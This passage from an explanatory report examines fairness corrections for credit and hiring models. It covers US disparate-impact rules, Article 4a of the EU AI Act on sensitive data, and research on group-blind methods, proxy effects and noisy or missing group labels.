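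Before the rule, lenders could also use race or sex to decide who was eligible for special credit programmes, which serve groups with poor access to loans. The rule bars for-profit lenders from doing so, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers.

The CFPB's new interpretation may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule vacated, and the case was still pending in summer 2026. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

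Disparate impact still applies to mortgages because the Supreme Court upheld it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, and that state laws recognising disparate impact remain in force. One state's law could therefore require a national lender to reduce disparities in its car loans there on grounds that federal credit law no longer recognises.

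### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European law treats this as a data protection matter. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act by adding Article 4a, on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Developers of high-risk systems may do this only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, keep the sensitive data secure, and record their reasons. They may not share the sensitive data with other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first.

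The amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, without requiring them to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the main duties for many high-risk systems now start in 2027 or 2028. The permission is meant to let developers prepare before then.

EG fits these terms well because a developer can train the model, check its error rates and then delete the group labels. A threshold optimiser needs the group of every future applicant, so the organisation would have to keep using group data for as long as it used the optimiser. It might argue that each decision is a new correction, but this use of the data is hard to justify as "strictly necessary" if EG could make the correction without needing the labels after training. However, a bank that bought its model could set cut-offs itself but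 could not pass its customers' ethnicity to the vendor for retraining. The article has been in force only since the summer, and it is not known how courts will interpret the deletion rule.

The special categories of data listed in *Article 4a* of the annotated Artificial Intelligence Act include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, which fall under ordinary data-protection rules. Article 4a permits only the processing of data. Discrimination law determines whether a bank may apply different cut-offs to women and men.

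### Treating people by proxy

Much of this law depends on whether a decision uses group membership. Lipton and colleagues argue that removing group membership from a model's inputs changes less than it seems. They studied methods that use it in training but produce a model that does not take it as an input, as EG does when the user leaves the sensitive attribute out of the features.

If the other features together reveal the group exactly, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and apply any group-specific rule. Lipton and colleagues consider such a model at least as legally suspect as one that takes the group as an input. More often the features only partly reveal the group, and the model then favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

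Their simulated example has 2,000 job applicants. Past employers hired purely on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair, which had no bearing on the job. A group-blind method trained to equalise hiring rates nearly succeeded by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

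Something similar happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after the researchers had relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to imitate past discrimination. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.59). The group-blind correction turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections, and five of those applicants were women.

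Separate cut-offs avoid this because they keep each group's members in order of their scores. This also explains the loss of accuracy. Suppose one rule selects the people in each group who are most likely to be positive. A second rule that selects as many people from each group can differ only by replacing some of them with less likely people from the same group. If it replaces 2 per cent of the population with people whose probability is 0.3 lower on average, accuracy falls by 2 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 1.2 percentage points.

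Lipton and colleagues compared separate cut-offs for each group with a group-blind method on five public datasets, holding accuracy at the level the group-blind method reached. On four datasets, separate cut-offs brought the ratio of the groups' selection rates to about 100 per cent. The group-blind method did so on only one of these four, and its ratios on the other three were 69 to 85 per cent. On the fifth dataset, which concerned income, the ratio was 53 per cent with separate cut-offs and 29 per cent with the group-blind method.

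These figures are weak evidence about EG, which the researchers did not test. Their group-blind method relies on an approximation that sometimes fails. On credit card data, it lowered accuracy from 82 to 74 per cent and made selection rates slightly less equal. The theorem also concerns selection rates, and Lipton and colleagues state that their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity. For FNR parity, however, Hardt and colleagues' optimality theorem implies the same ranking, because no group-blind classifier can beat the best separate cut-offs when the true probabilities are known.

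The ranking doesn't matter to a lender that may not use separate cut-offs, because it has to choose between a group-blind correction and none. Its main concern should be who loses within each group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, a 2020 follow-up, describes a further harm in the admissions case. The correction favours applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning is then worse off, and women have a reason to avoid the fields where they are scarcest.

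### When the recorded group is wrong

Organisations that lack group labels often estimate them, for instance by predicting race from surnames. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked whether a correction based on wrong labels can do more harm than good. They studied the version of Hardt and colleagues' method that randomly changes yes-or-no predictions. They assumed that the labels are wrong only when the engineer sets the correction, not when the classifier makes decisions. This could happen if an employer buys unreliable data to set the correction, then asks applicants directly which group they belong to.

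They proved that neither the FNR gap nor the FPR gap can grow if two conditions hold:

1. Among people with the same true group and true label, mistakes in the recorded group are unrelated to the classifier's prediction.
2. Among people with the same true label, the shares of the two groups recorded wrongly add up to no more than 100 per cent, and neither share is 100 per cent by itself.

The second condition allows nearly half of each group to have the wrong label. But both conditions are needed. Awasthi and colleagues constructed cases in which a moderate breach of the first, or a minimal breach of the second, widened a gap.

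Random mistakes in recorded group membership weaken the correction, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier finds 80 per cent of the actual positives in group A and 60 per cent in group B, the groups have equally many actual positives, and a fifth of the recorded groups are wrong. Because each recorded group mixes members of both, the true positive rate (TPR) is 76 per cent for people recorded as A and 64 per cent for those recorded as B. The engineer sees a gap of 12 points instead of 20 and closes it by withdrawing about 16 per cent of A's positive predictions at random. Applied to the true groups, this correction lowers A's TPR to 67 per cent and leaves a gap of 7 points.

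If the group labels are just as unreliable when decisions are made, the remaining gap is 12 points. Worse, an audit using the same records would show no gap. Awasthi and colleagues left this case for future work, though it is likely wherever a program guesses people's race.

Another test used real data on 1,885 people to predict who had used a drug in the past decade. A second model predicted each person's gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40 per cent of the time. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, before and after the correction based on these predictions, averaged over 200 runs.

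| Drug | FNR gap | FPR gap | Error, uncorrected | Error, guessed gender | Error, true gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 8.5 → 7.6 | 10.6 → 6.5 | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 7.4 → 6.4 | 13.2 → 10.0 | 35.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.2 → 9.1 | 5.2 → 7.3 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

Most of the gaps narrowed slightly. Cannabis was an exception, which Awasthi and colleagues attribute to the small sample because the FPR gap there widened even with the true gender. The correction added less error with guessed gender than with true gender because it changed fewer predictions. A study with unreliable group labels can therefore underestimate the error that parity adds. In one simulation, however, a small amount of noise raised the error slightly, from 40.0 to 40.7 per cent.

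The first condition is the main concern in practice. When the researchers corrupted group labels in the Adult data only for people the classifier had misclassified, the gaps grew sharply even at moderate levels of corruption. Guessing group membership from surnames could violate the condition more mildly if the guesses are least accurate for people whose surnames and incomes are both atypical of their group.

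Random mistakes in recorded group membership are less of a problem for EG if its model does not use the group. In the invented example, the recorded gap of any such model is three fifths of the true gap, so closing the recorded gap also closes the true one. If the slack allows a recorded gap of 5 points, the true gap can be 8.3 points. This holds only if the mistakes are unrelated to the model's features. It also assumes plenty of data, because converting the recorded gap to the true one multiplies its sampling error by five thirds. Tomar's audit found that chance alone could produce apparent harm in small groups.

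### When the group is missing

People who decline to state their group are mainly a problem for a threshold optimiser, which needs a cut-off for them. In the example that introduced the method, a common cut-off of 0.50 left an FNR gap of 25 points. If a random 30 per cent of each group did not state their group and got that common cut-off, the overall gap would be 7.5 points, even if the FNRs were equal among the rest. EG can handle such applicants easily, provided the people who gave their group for the training data are similar to those who did not.

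Neither method can run without any group labels. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed an alternative that limits the worst error rate any sizeable group could have, without knowing who belongs to it. Awasthi and colleagues compared it with equalized-odds post-processing in a simulation where a badly served group gradually shrinks, which makes the classifier even worse for those who stay. Both approaches helped prevent this feedback loop, and post-processing did so even with very inaccurate group labels.
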